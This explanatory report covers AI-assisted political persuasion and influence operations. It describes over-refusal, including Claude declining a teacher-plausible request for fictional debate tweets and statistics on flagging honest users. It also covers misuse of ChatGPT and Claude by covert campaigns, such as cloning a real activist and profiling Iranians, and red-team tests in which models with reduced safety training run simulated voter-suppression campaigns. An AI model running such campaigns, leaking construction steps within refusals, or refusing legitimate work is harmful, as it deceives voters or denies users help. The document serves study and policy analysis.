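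*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a Russian operation in which ChatGPT had a smaller role. The operation promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that published a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong people. None of the site's articles came from OpenAI's models. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and one of them also used it for German-language posts criticising Ukraine and the German government.

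The most personal targeting was in an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. The operators collected material from over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. These profiles could endanger people even if the operation's messages persuaded nobody. The operators also had Claude imitate a real activist on Telegram and discuss politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. In experiments on persuasive chatbots, participants talk to a stranger rather than to someone they believe they know.

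Other operations have been less elaborate. In June 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to China that had used ChatGPT to write posts and make cartoons about US tariffs and data centres. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants that encouraged an influencer to keep criticising the United States. The campaigns did not appear to be effective, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). Zimmermann's *OpenAI bans 'false front' influence operations in Russia and Iran* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned more operations in those two countries in October.

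### The Breakout Scale

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation. The scale has six categories based on how far content spreads across platforms and communities. Category One content stays within one community on one platform. Anthropic uses Category Two for operations that appear on several platforms but show no sign of reaching real communities. OpenAI describes Category Three operations as appearing on several platforms with some signs of a real audience. According to Anthropic, higher categories require evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

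These are the ratings for OpenAI's Russian case and eight of the nine cases in Anthropic's report:

| Operation | Main activity | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets posing as grassroots opinion | One |
| French agency | About 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Malaysia | Voter profiling, fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| MEK-linked | Profiles of Iranians and a cloned activist | Two |
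| Bangladesh | Fake news videos for rural viewers | Three |
| Iranian state bodies | Propaganda plans and posts in several languages | Three |
| United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencers and ghost-written UN testimony | Three |
| Burke Institute (OpenAI) | Promotion of a fake expert community | Three (lower end) |
| Central African Republic | Pro-Russian radio and Telegram content | Four |

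The operation in the Central African Republic got the highest rating because a local radio station broadcast its content every day. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner had found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created the station in 2017. The means of reaching listeners therefore existed long before anyone used Claude to write scripts. Anthropic likewise found that operations reached the most real people when state media distributed their content.

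The companies do not always apply the categories consistently, so a one-category difference between operations may mean very little. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. The operation should be in Category Two by the standard Anthropic used for Malaysia and the French agency.

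The scale also measures exposure rather than persuasion. A video that a million people scroll past can rate higher than a letter that changes the minds of ten officials. The operation that Anthropic linked to the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, where the audience is small but influential. Its rating depends mostly on its social media accounts and reflects little of any effect it had on diplomats.

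### What threat reports select for

The cases in these reports are not a representative sample of misuse. Anthropic says it chose "the most notable and novel" ones. An operation with fake newsrooms and foreign intelligence links is more notable than a candidate who breaks OpenAI's rules by having ChatGPT write honest advertisements, but the second kind of violation may be far more common. The number of published cases therefore can't show how often people misuse chatbots or whether misuse is increasing.

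A company can also report only what it detects on its own service, which leaves out open-weight models. Operators may divide their work between several products, so each company might see only a small, harmless-looking part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other companies' models.

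Anthropic often finds an operation while its operators are still planning it and writing the material, and bans the account before the operation can build an audience. A Category Two rating may therefore reflect how quickly Anthropic acted as much as how badly the operators did. Once content leaves Claude, Anthropic has to rely on public posts and information from other companies and researchers.

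The companies also have an interest in how these reports look, since each published case shows them catching people. Outsiders can check some of the evidence, such as the fake websites, but not the conversations with the chatbot. Some cases have independent support. For example, All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that led it to the radio operation and separately confirmed the identities of the people involved.

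### The gap between experiments and elections

In experiments, a conversation with a chatbot can move opinions by 10 points or more, yet the covert operations on record mostly failed to find an audience. Simon thinks these findings are consistent because the bottleneck is getting people's attention. He reports that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message, so a static message would have the same total effect if it reached about one and a half times as many people. Only about one in a hundred of Vector's texts leads to a conversation, and far more people probably read the first text, so the human-written text may well persuade more voters in total than the AI does.

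Chatbot conversations could have a real effect that is too small for anyone to notice. If 1% of the people a campaign texts have a conversation, and its effect is the 13 points that Chen and colleagues found in their first experiment, support among everyone texted rises by 0.13 points. A trial would need about 2.3 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that, or nearly twice as many people in total as all the texts Vector had sent. But in a district where a campaign texted 300,000 voters, the same effect would mean about 390 extra supporters, which could decide a very close race.

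Effects of about this size do exist. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds* describes research in which text messages raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 voters per thousand people. Researchers can study turnout on a very large scale because official records show who voted, but to study persuasion they have to rely on surveys, which are expensive and which many people ignore.

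The effects of covert operations are even harder to measure, because there is no control group and researchers rarely know who saw the messages, but low engagement does limit how much an operation can have achieved. Stop News, a Russian operation whose renewed activity OpenAI described in 2025, had only 172 followers on its main Africa-focused X account. The Burke Institute operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, which is enough for some influence, although those followers may already agree with them.

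The difficulty of detecting effects is a good reason not to conclude that they are zero, but it doesn't support fears of large ones. If chatbots were moving whole electorates by 10 points, ordinary polls would show it. The present evidence fits small effects in a few places better than it fits mass persuasion or no effect. This assessment leaves out harms that don't depend on persuasion, such as false allegations against a Malaysian politician or a file on an Iranian's arrest history.

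At least for AI texting, a campaign could learn much more without sending millions of messages. It could wait until voters reply, then randomly assign half of them to the AI agent and half to a short, neutral answer, and survey both groups later. With 25,000 people, this test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.8 points if everyone answered the survey, or about 5.6 points if only a tenth did. Either level of precision would be enough to show whether an effect as large as the experiment's 13 points also occurs among real voters.

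## Technical safeguards and how developers test them

AI companies try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse some requests, giving them standing instructions, scanning conversations automatically, watching for suspicious accounts, and banning the people who run them. Some also mark the images their models make. These safeguards stop many blatant requests but are weaker against deceptive targeting, because whether a message is deceptive often depends on facts the chatbot doesn't have, such as who will sign it.

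### Safeguards that work on the conversation

Once a model has learned to produce text, its developer trains it further by rewarding good answers, including refusals when appropriate. Anthropic also uses this stage to teach Claude to treat opposing political views with equal care. A trained refusal works in every product built on the model. But the model usually has little information beyond the current conversation, so it largely has to accept the user's stated purpose. This training also works better at some companies than others, as Kowal and colleagues found when they asked models to argue for appalling acts.

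A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A company can rewrite it in an afternoon, for example just before an election, whereas retraining the model takes much longer. But the prompt covers only the company's own app, because developers who use the API write their own instructions.

A classifier is a separate program that reads the request, the answer or both, and estimates whether they break a rule. Checking the answer helps because a harmless-looking request can produce a harmful reply. When the classifier flags a chat, the company can block it, pass it to a different model or record it for someone to review later. The company also sets the threshold for flagging, and a lower threshold catches more misuse but flags more honest users.

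### The same request from a charity and a fraud

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a warm, hundred-word letter asking people over 70 to give £10 to help older neighbours heat their homes this winter. A charity might ask for this, and so might someone collecting money for a charity that doesn't exist. Both the requests and the letters could be identical. The difference is where the money goes, and training can't teach a model to work that out from the request.

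Developers have to decide how suspicious to be of such requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a request for tweets in which several fictional people react to a debate. Claude declined because the tweets could serve as templates for fake grassroots support. Anthropic counts this as an improvement on the previous model, and it may be, but a teacher preparing a lesson on political rhetoric could want the same tweets. Whether refusing does more good than harm depends on how many of the people who ask are honest, which Anthropic's test doesn't measure.

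Sometimes the model can help with part of a request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 (available to the public, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1) gives the example of a novelist's scene in which someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling places. Claude helped with the scene but left out the words of the call, which would have worked just as well on real voters. The novelist loses very little by this omission, but the approach can't help with the heating appeal, because its useful and dangerous parts are the same hundred words.

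### Why most alarms are false

Misuse is also rare compared with ordinary use, so even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company handles 10 million chats about elections, and 0.1% of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful chats and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 99,900 | 108,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 9,890,100 | 9,891,100 |
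| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 108,900 flags are right, or about 8%. If the company blocked every flagged chat, it would turn away eleven honest users for each dishonest one. Having people review the flags instead, at two minutes each, would take 3,630 hours.

Catching every harmful chat would raise the share of correct flags only to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. When misuse is this rare, false alarms on honest users matter most, so a company that reports only how much misuse its classifier catches leaves out the more important number.

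Measuring a low error rate requires a large test. Claude Mythos 5.1 refused none of the 300 legitimate election requests that Anthropic tried. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to 1%. A 1% rate would mean 99,900 wrongful refusals among the harmless chats in this example. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would require about 3,000 requests with no refusals.

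### Patterns across accounts

The real charity and the fake one may be easier to tell apart by their other activity, so companies look at whole accounts and at groups of accounts that seem to act together. A request for one comment in the voice of a worried parent could be for a play, but the Kenyan operation described earlier asked for batches of 50 tweets posing as grassroots opinion, which is much harder to explain innocently.

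Reviewing accounts rather than individual chats can also reduce false alarms. Suppose the 10 million chats came from 500,000 accounts with 20 chats each, and 500 of those accounts produced all the harmful chats. If the company reviewed only accounts with at least three flagged chats, it would find nearly all 500 harmful accounts, along with about 500 harmless ones. About half of the reviewed accounts would be harmful, compared with 8% of the flagged chats.

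That is optimistic, because it assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated. A classifier that wrongly flags one heating appeal as a scam will probably flag the charity's next nineteen too. An advertising agency with forty honest clients may also look like an influence operation, while a lobbyist who needs ten misleading letters to officials will not stand out.

A company also sees less of how its model is used when customers access it through another company. Anthropic said in *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) that it audited how customers used its API and worked with Amazon and Google to detect election misuse of Claude on their cloud services.

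Monitoring also reduces honest users' privacy, because software, and sometimes employees, will examine political conversations. OpenAI promises privacy safeguards and clear review processes, but people outside the company can't easily check how well they work.

### Investigations and bans

Human investigators can use evidence from outside the conversation. They could check whether the heating charity is registered, find its letters online and ask other companies or researchers about it. This makes them the best safeguard against the fake charity, but investigations are slow, and there are far too many flags to investigate them all.

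Bans can also come too late, as with the Malaysian election platform. A ban stops the user from writing more letters with that account, but it doesn't affect letters already sent.

### Marks of origin on images

OpenAI is marking the images its models generate in two ways. It embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, in the picture itself, and attaches a signed record to the file using a standard called C2PA. OpenAI uses both because the watermark can survive a screenshot, while the record holds more information about where the image came from. It is also previewing a public website where anyone can check an image for these marks.

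The website can show that an image came from OpenAI's tools. If it finds no mark, the image might be a photograph or come from another company's model. The marks also don't show whether an image is misleading. If the library volunteers used ChatGPT to draw the planned reading room, their leaflet would carry a mark even though nothing in it was misleading. There would be no mark on an old photograph with a false caption. OpenAI says these tools are not a complete solution to election deception.

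Since October 2026, OpenAI has also made ChatGPT use a cartoon style for election scenes that show interference or might discourage voting. Viewers can tell that a cartoon isn't a photograph without using a website to check for a hidden mark.

Neither measure covers text, which makes up most of the targeted messages in this field. Claude produces only text, so marking images is hardly relevant to Anthropic.

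### Anthropic's election tests

In April 2026 Anthropic published results from testing its models on 600 election requests modelled on how people talk to Claude. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which is about one mistake.

Anthropic lists "creating campaign content" as an example of a legitimate request, while OpenAI forbids campaign messages at scale. A chatbot could therefore get a perfect score on Anthropic's test by writing text that OpenAI would want it to refuse. The score measures how well Claude follows Anthropic's policy, so comparing it with another company's refusal rate would be meaningless unless both used the same rules. OpenAI's account of its 2026 election safeguards describes monitoring and enforcement but doesn't include refusal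 rates.

Claude did less well in simulated conversations that followed the steps someone might take to build an influence operation. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Anthropic says the released models have extra monitoring and a system prompt to reduce the risk further.

By July the test used a new set of conversations, with twelve scenarios run ten times each. Anthropic reported a score of 91% for Opus 5, so the model gave an inappropriate answer in about 11 of the 120 conversations. Because the test had changed, the score doesn't show whether Opus 5 was better or worse than Opus 4.7.

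One of the scenarios was psychographic voter targeting, which means choosing messages to suit voters' personalities or values. In July this potentially violated Anthropic's policy, but in November the company removed its rule against voter targeting. Unless Anthropic changes the scenario, it may now be rewarding Claude for refusing something the policy no longer specifically forbids.

The September results for Mythos 5.1 were similar. It made one mistake in 300 harmful requests and behaved appropriately in 90% of the longer conversations. The system prompt had no clear effect in those conversations. With it, the version on Claude.ai scored 88%, Opus 5 scored 91% (the same as without it) and the older Fable 5 scored 93% (up from 88%), with margins of error of four to six points. On other subjects, such as eating disorders, the system prompt did make Claude's answers safer.

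Longer conversations also revealed a failure that counting refusals would miss. A simulated user kept asking for a list of supporters with invented identities, and Mythos 5.1 kept declining. But it described in prose, in its refusals, how someone could put such a list together, which Anthropic acknowledges could make the job easier.

Claude refused harmful requests less reliably when it operated a computer than when it only answered in writing. Anthropic gave its models 112 harmful tasks, including surveillance and collecting data without authorisation. Without additional safeguards, Opus 5 refused 94% and Mythos 5.1 refused 86%. For microtargeting, this result may matter more than the near-perfect scores on written requests, because a chatbot that operates a computer could gather data itself instead of relying on the user to supply it.

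### Tests of autonomous influence campaigns

Anthropic also tests whether a model could run a whole influence operation. In April, with safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, completed more than half of the tasks.

In the later version of the test, the model works in a simulation of several social media platforms. It has to run a campaign lasting several weeks while the platforms ban accounts and limit activity. In one scenario it tries to discourage supporters of a candidate from voting. In the other it looks for divisions between demographic groups and inflames them with emotional messages suited to each culture, which is a form of microtargeting. The models in this test have reduced safety training, because Anthropic wants to know what they can do when they don't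 refuse. These are the median scores out of 32 at the highest difficulty, as Anthropic reported them in July and September:

| Model with reduced safety training | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The fully trained versions refused both scenarios. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would still need substantial human direction. Less than six weeks later, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with the higher of its two danger levels for manipulation.

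A model reaches Tier 1, the lower level, if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure work for a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run deceptive operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

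Anthropic called the Tier 2 result inconclusive for two reasons. First, Mythos 5.1 came close to the maximum score, so the test can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even more capable one. Second, the targets were other copies of Claude playing social media users, so the test didn't show whether real people would have trusted the fake accounts or changed their minds.

Both reasons are sound, but Anthropic has been more cautious about other dangers. When it couldn't be sure whether Opus 5 could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, it applied the protections meant for a model that could. The difference may be justified, since such a weapon could kill many people and the released model refuses to run influence campaigns. Still, "inconclusive" leaves unclear what Anthropic would do differently if the answer were yes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos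 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the next model's biology tests, asking what score would have crossed the threshold. The November system card for that model covers influence campaigns again.

### Google DeepMind's studies with people

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and then either talked to Gemini or read a set of cards. Gemini and the cards each argued for one side. Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

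Gemini had the same hidden goal in both conditions. In one, it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other, it was told not to deceive anyone or make things up. A second model then counted the tactics in the policy conversations and found them in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and attacks on other groups. An honest campaign that gives a chatbot a goal and tells it not to lie may therefore still get some manipulative replies.

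On public policy, people who talked to Gemini changed their views more often than those who read the cards, and were more willing to sign a petition. Telling Gemini to manipulate more than tripled the share of manipulative replies but made no significant difference to these results. In the investment study, manipulation strengthened more people's existing views. On supplements, Gemini without the manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views, while the manipulative version changed more people's minds.

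Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not reliably predict how well it persuades. A classifier that removed every appeal to guilt from a campaign's messages would make them fairer, but the campaign might still win over just as many people. This is a good reason to test tactics and effects separately, and it weakens the case for judging a model's danger from transcripts alone, as developers must do when they have no human participants.

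Tests that use simulated people may also give misleading results. When Akbulut and colleagues generated conversations without real participants, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often than it did with humans, probably because the simulated people behaved differently from real ones. Anthropic's simulated social media users could distort its results similarly.

Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Many recorded influence operations targeted people in Africa and Asia, so developers may learn little about the people most exposed to misuse by testing safety on Americans.

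The studies did not test Google's safeguards. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) says the studies measured what the model could do in a controlled setting, which does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. The cards are also a weak comparison because people couldn't question them, so Gemini's lead on public policy may show only that a conversation persuades better than a few cards.

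### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding which dangerous abilities to look for and what protections each requires. In its first framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own, and graded each risk from low to critical.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) left persuasion to the usage rules and monitoring described earlier, and to the company's guidelines for how models should behave. OpenAI would now track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, but it did not say which of these conditions persuasion failed to meet. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Goldman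 and Kahn that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

The evidence on persuasion partly supports OpenAI's position. The effects of conversations fade over months, and most covert operations fail to find an audience, so the harm is seldom instantaneous or permanent. Tests before release also can't show whether an operator's messages will reach any readers.

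But persuasion can be measured, and a company that doesn't test for it before release can make a model more persuasive without noticing. In the large UK experiments described earlier, the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but less accurate. Monitoring for influence operations would not have detected that change, because it affected everyone who used the model.

OpenAI lists manipulation as a risk again in a later document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, is one of the framework's four systemic risks. OpenAI sets out three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it doesn't commit to a test or a limit for it. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says that monitoring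 after release may deal with the risks of manipulation better than testing beforehand.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level", a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm, for harmful manipulation to its framework. This level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation. King also calls it exploratory, but Google at least has a method for testing for it with human participants.

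Google's level covers a chatbot that talks to its target, Anthropic's tiers cover a model that can run a deceptive campaign, and OpenAI's definition covers coordinated efforts to manipulate the public. None of them covers a truthful letter that a campaign sends to a woman because she is lonely. That omission is reasonable in documents about severe harm, but it means that usage policies are the only company safeguard that might apply to such a letter.

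### Models that users run themselves

Most of these safeguards work only while the company runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its trained refusals, but not the company's system prompt, classifiers or account checks. Images carry a mark of origin only if whoever runs the model adds one. Even the refusals are less dependable, because anyone who has the model can weaken them with further training. They may also be weak from the start, as in Begmuratov's test with conspiracy theories.

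Models with reduced safety training scored 28.5 and 29.5 in Anthropic's tests. If a developer released an open-weight model as capable as Mythos 5.1, its users might be able to get similar performance on their own computers. The tests used a simulation, so the scores are better evidence of skill at organising a campaign than of success with real people.

Other organisations would still have some control over distribution. Social networks can remove fake accounts, advertising platforms can check who is paying, and phone companies can block bulk texts. An operator with an open-weight model also has the same trouble getting attention as everyone else.

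Refusing to write a short message probably prevents very little, for the same reason that OpenAI's ban on campaign emails does. Refusing to run an entire campaign is more useful, as long as the models that do it best stay on their developers' computers. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's test suggests that how well a model can run a campaign still depends heavily on which model it is.

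## Laws on targeting, manipulation and AI in campaigns

Laws can restrain campaigns that company policies can't, such as one that runs an open-weight model on its own computer. But hardly any law restricts what a chatbot writes. Most regulate how campaigns use personal data to choose who gets a message, how they deliver it, or whether they deceive the recipient. The European Union is strictest about data. The United States has concentrated on deception and on certain phone calls. Brazil has rules on data, delivery and deception, and also limits what chatbots may tell voters.

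### Personal data in EU political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) covers political advertising in elections and referendums down to local level, so it would cover a vote on a town library. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. It leaves the content of advertisements alone. But a campaign may use personal data to choose who sees an online advertisement only if:

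- whoever controls the data collected it from the person concerned
- that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent
- the targeting involves no profiling with sensitive data, such as religion, ethnicity, health or political opinions

A bought list fails this test even if everyone on it agreed to receive advertising, because the campaign didn't collect the data itself. Consent doesn't make profiling by religion lawful either. The ban also covers guesses about people's beliefs. According to the regulation's preamble, sorting people into religious or political categories counts as profiling with sensitive data, even if the sorting is based on innocuous facts and gets their beliefs wrong.

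The requirement for extra consent has an exception for newsletters and messages to members. The library volunteers could email the same newsletter to all their subscribers without the extra consent, but they would lose the exception if they used what they knew about subscribers to send the homework message to parents and the reading-group message to retired people.

A targeted online advertisement must also come with a notice explaining which groups the campaign targeted, what kinds of data it used, why it chose those criteria, and whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the advertisement. If the volunteers emailed their letter about the coffee morning, the lonely woman who received it could learn why they had picked her, though they would not have to tell her that a chatbot wrote it. The notice answers much of the objection that targeting is hidden influence, but only if she reads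 it.

Separate labelling rules apply to paid advertising services, including those that distribute printed leaflets. The label must name the sponsor, and a fuller notice must name the payer if that is someone else. The building contractor behind "Pensioners for the Library" would therefore have to be named. But he might avoid this if he wrote the leaflet himself, paid only a printer, and had his own staff deliver it, because the European Union treats printing as an ancillary service and exempts in-house work from the rules.

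The regulation's treatment of chatbot developers is less clear. Preparing an advertisement counts as a political advertising service, and writing the whole text influences the content too much to be a merely ancillary service, so a developer that sold campaign writing might be covered. Even then, its main duties would be to ask whether the advertisement was political, keep records and pass information on, and it would not have to refuse the work.

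Data-protection authorities can fine those who break the targeting rules up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for breaking the labelling rules is 6% of annual income, budget or turnover.

Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in 2025, which the regulation did not require, complaining that its rules were too broad or unworkable. The library volunteers could no longer advertise through Meta, even with a single untargeted message to the whole town. They could still post on Facebook for free, and the labelling rules generally don't apply to unpaid posts.

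### Manipulation and voting in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, bans some manipulative systems outright. The ban, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

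The last condition, harm, excludes many cases. The chatbots that secretly promoted sponsored books in the shopping experiment might meet every condition except that one. The ban would be much more likely to apply to a chatbot that used the same methods to talk a pensioner into a ruinous investment.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's ban on manipulative AI applies even if the developer did not intend to manipulate anyone. A company could therefore break it by training a chatbot to maximise sales, if the chatbot learned to deceive people in harmful ways. But a truthful campaign leaflet is unlikely to impair anyone's ability to decide, and it is uncertain whether a changed vote would count as significant harm.

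A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too applies only where a system distorts behaviour and the harm is significant, so it would not stop a clinic from using AI to write to pensioners about flu.

Most election tools fall under a different part of the Act, which permits "high-risk" systems but requires their developers to assess and manage the risks first. One high-risk category covers systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. The European Commission's *Recital 62* gives the aim as protecting democracy, the rule of law and the right to vote without undue outside interference. The category excludes tools whose output voters do not see directly, such as software for organising a campaign.

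In draft guidance, the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that talks to voters to win support for a candidate | Yes |
| System that targets and delivers political advertisements | Yes |
| App that matches voters to parties | Yes |
| Tool that drafts slogans for a party to review and send | No |
| Tool that picks topics for a campaign to focus on | No |
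| Tool that predicts which past donors will give again | No |

So the law also treats a chatbot that advises campaigners differently from one that speaks to voters. The high-risk rules would not apply if the library volunteers asked a chatbot for arguments and a draft, but they would apply to a company like Convos if it offered European campaigns an agent that answered voters' texts.

The boundary is less clear for analysis. A system that scores voters may produce only a spreadsheet that no voter sees, but the campaign may use it to decide who receives which message. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) argues that such "Cambridge Analytica-style" systems should count as high-risk when their results feed directly into messages to voters. That seems right, since otherwise a developer could avoid the rules by selling scoring and delivery as separate products.

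General-purpose chatbots are another uncertain case. The draft guidelines exclude those with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that declines to give voting advice. The European Partnership for Democracy infers that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voting-advice tool, and wants the Commission to specify which safeguards are sufficient. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

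None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for election systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

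Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have other duties under the Act, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code lists harmful manipulation, including personalised targeting of large populations, as one of four risks they must assess. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation for this reason. The code addresses what a model could do on a large scale and doesn't require a chatbot to refuse to write any particular letter.

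### Deepfake laws in the United States

US federal law doesn't require campaigns to get consent before targeting voters. Most new laws on AI in campaigns deal instead with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of a person. More than two dozen states have passed such laws. Some ban deceptive deepfakes close to an election, while others allow them with a label.

Federal judges have struck down several of these laws. California's AB 2839 banned maliciously distributing "materially deceptive" election content from 120 days before an election and, in some cases, until 60 days after it. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, challenged the law, and Judge John Mendez blocked it in October 2024 because it was not tailored narrowly enough to justify restricting speech, according to JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election*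 (2024).

A federal judge struck down California's ban on "deepfake" election ads in August 2025. Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025) quotes his finding that the ban was "stifling too much speech" while also compelling speech selectively. He accepted that digitally altered content raised a new question, but AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* reports that he concluded the rise of AI did not justify departing from established free-speech principles.

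The same month, Mendez struck down a second California law, AB 2655, which would have required social media platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates near an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He objected that a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

Hawaii's law was broader, covering deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or changing how people voted. Judge Shanlyn Park found that the law discriminated by content and by speaker, according to The Washington Times (2026). State and Federal Communications' *Hawaii's Election Deepfake Law Struck Down* (2026) reports that the court permanently barred the state from enforcing it. These rulings don't bind judges elsewhere, so other states still have similar laws. A law that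 only required a clear label might fare better in court.

The proposed Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban people nationwide from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or images of candidates for federal office, with exceptions for news and satire. It would face the same free-speech objections as the state laws. It also wouldn't apply to the library vote, which has no federal candidate, or to the written messages that make up most chatbot targeting.

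### Robocalls and commercial deception

A rule on how messages are delivered has held up better. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an artificial or recorded voice, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A campaign therefore needs a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an AI voice, whatever the call is about and whether or not it is true. The rules for political calls to landlines are looser, and the ruling doesn't cover typed conversations with an AI agent.

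The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive commercial practices, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the words. It covers a seller who uses false health claims to frighten pensioners into buying vitamins, and the commission has also pursued sham charities. A truthful but worrying advertisement for the vitamins would probably be legal, unless it left out something that made the overall impression misleading. The Act does not cover a candidate's appeal for votes, because that isn't commerce.

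### Free speech and truthful messages

Under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, a law that restricts political speech because of its content usually has to pass "strict scrutiny", which few laws do. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

The First Amendment protects some false statements. In the 2012 *Alvarez* case, the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that falsity alone does not remove a statement's First Amendment protection, although some courts might treat deepfakes differently. If states struggle to ban false videos, they would find it much harder to ban a true letter because of whom it addresses. Preventing persuasion can hardly be a compelling interest, since political speech is meant to persuade.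 The measured benefit of tailoring is also small, so it would be difficult to argue that a ban was necessary.

The law can also protect anonymous campaigning. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio against a proposed school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her, and in 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets was unconstitutional. A state therefore could not outlaw every unsigned leaflet, but it could probably make the contractor report what he paid for the library leaflets, because the Court has been much more willing to uphold disclosure rules for campaign spending.

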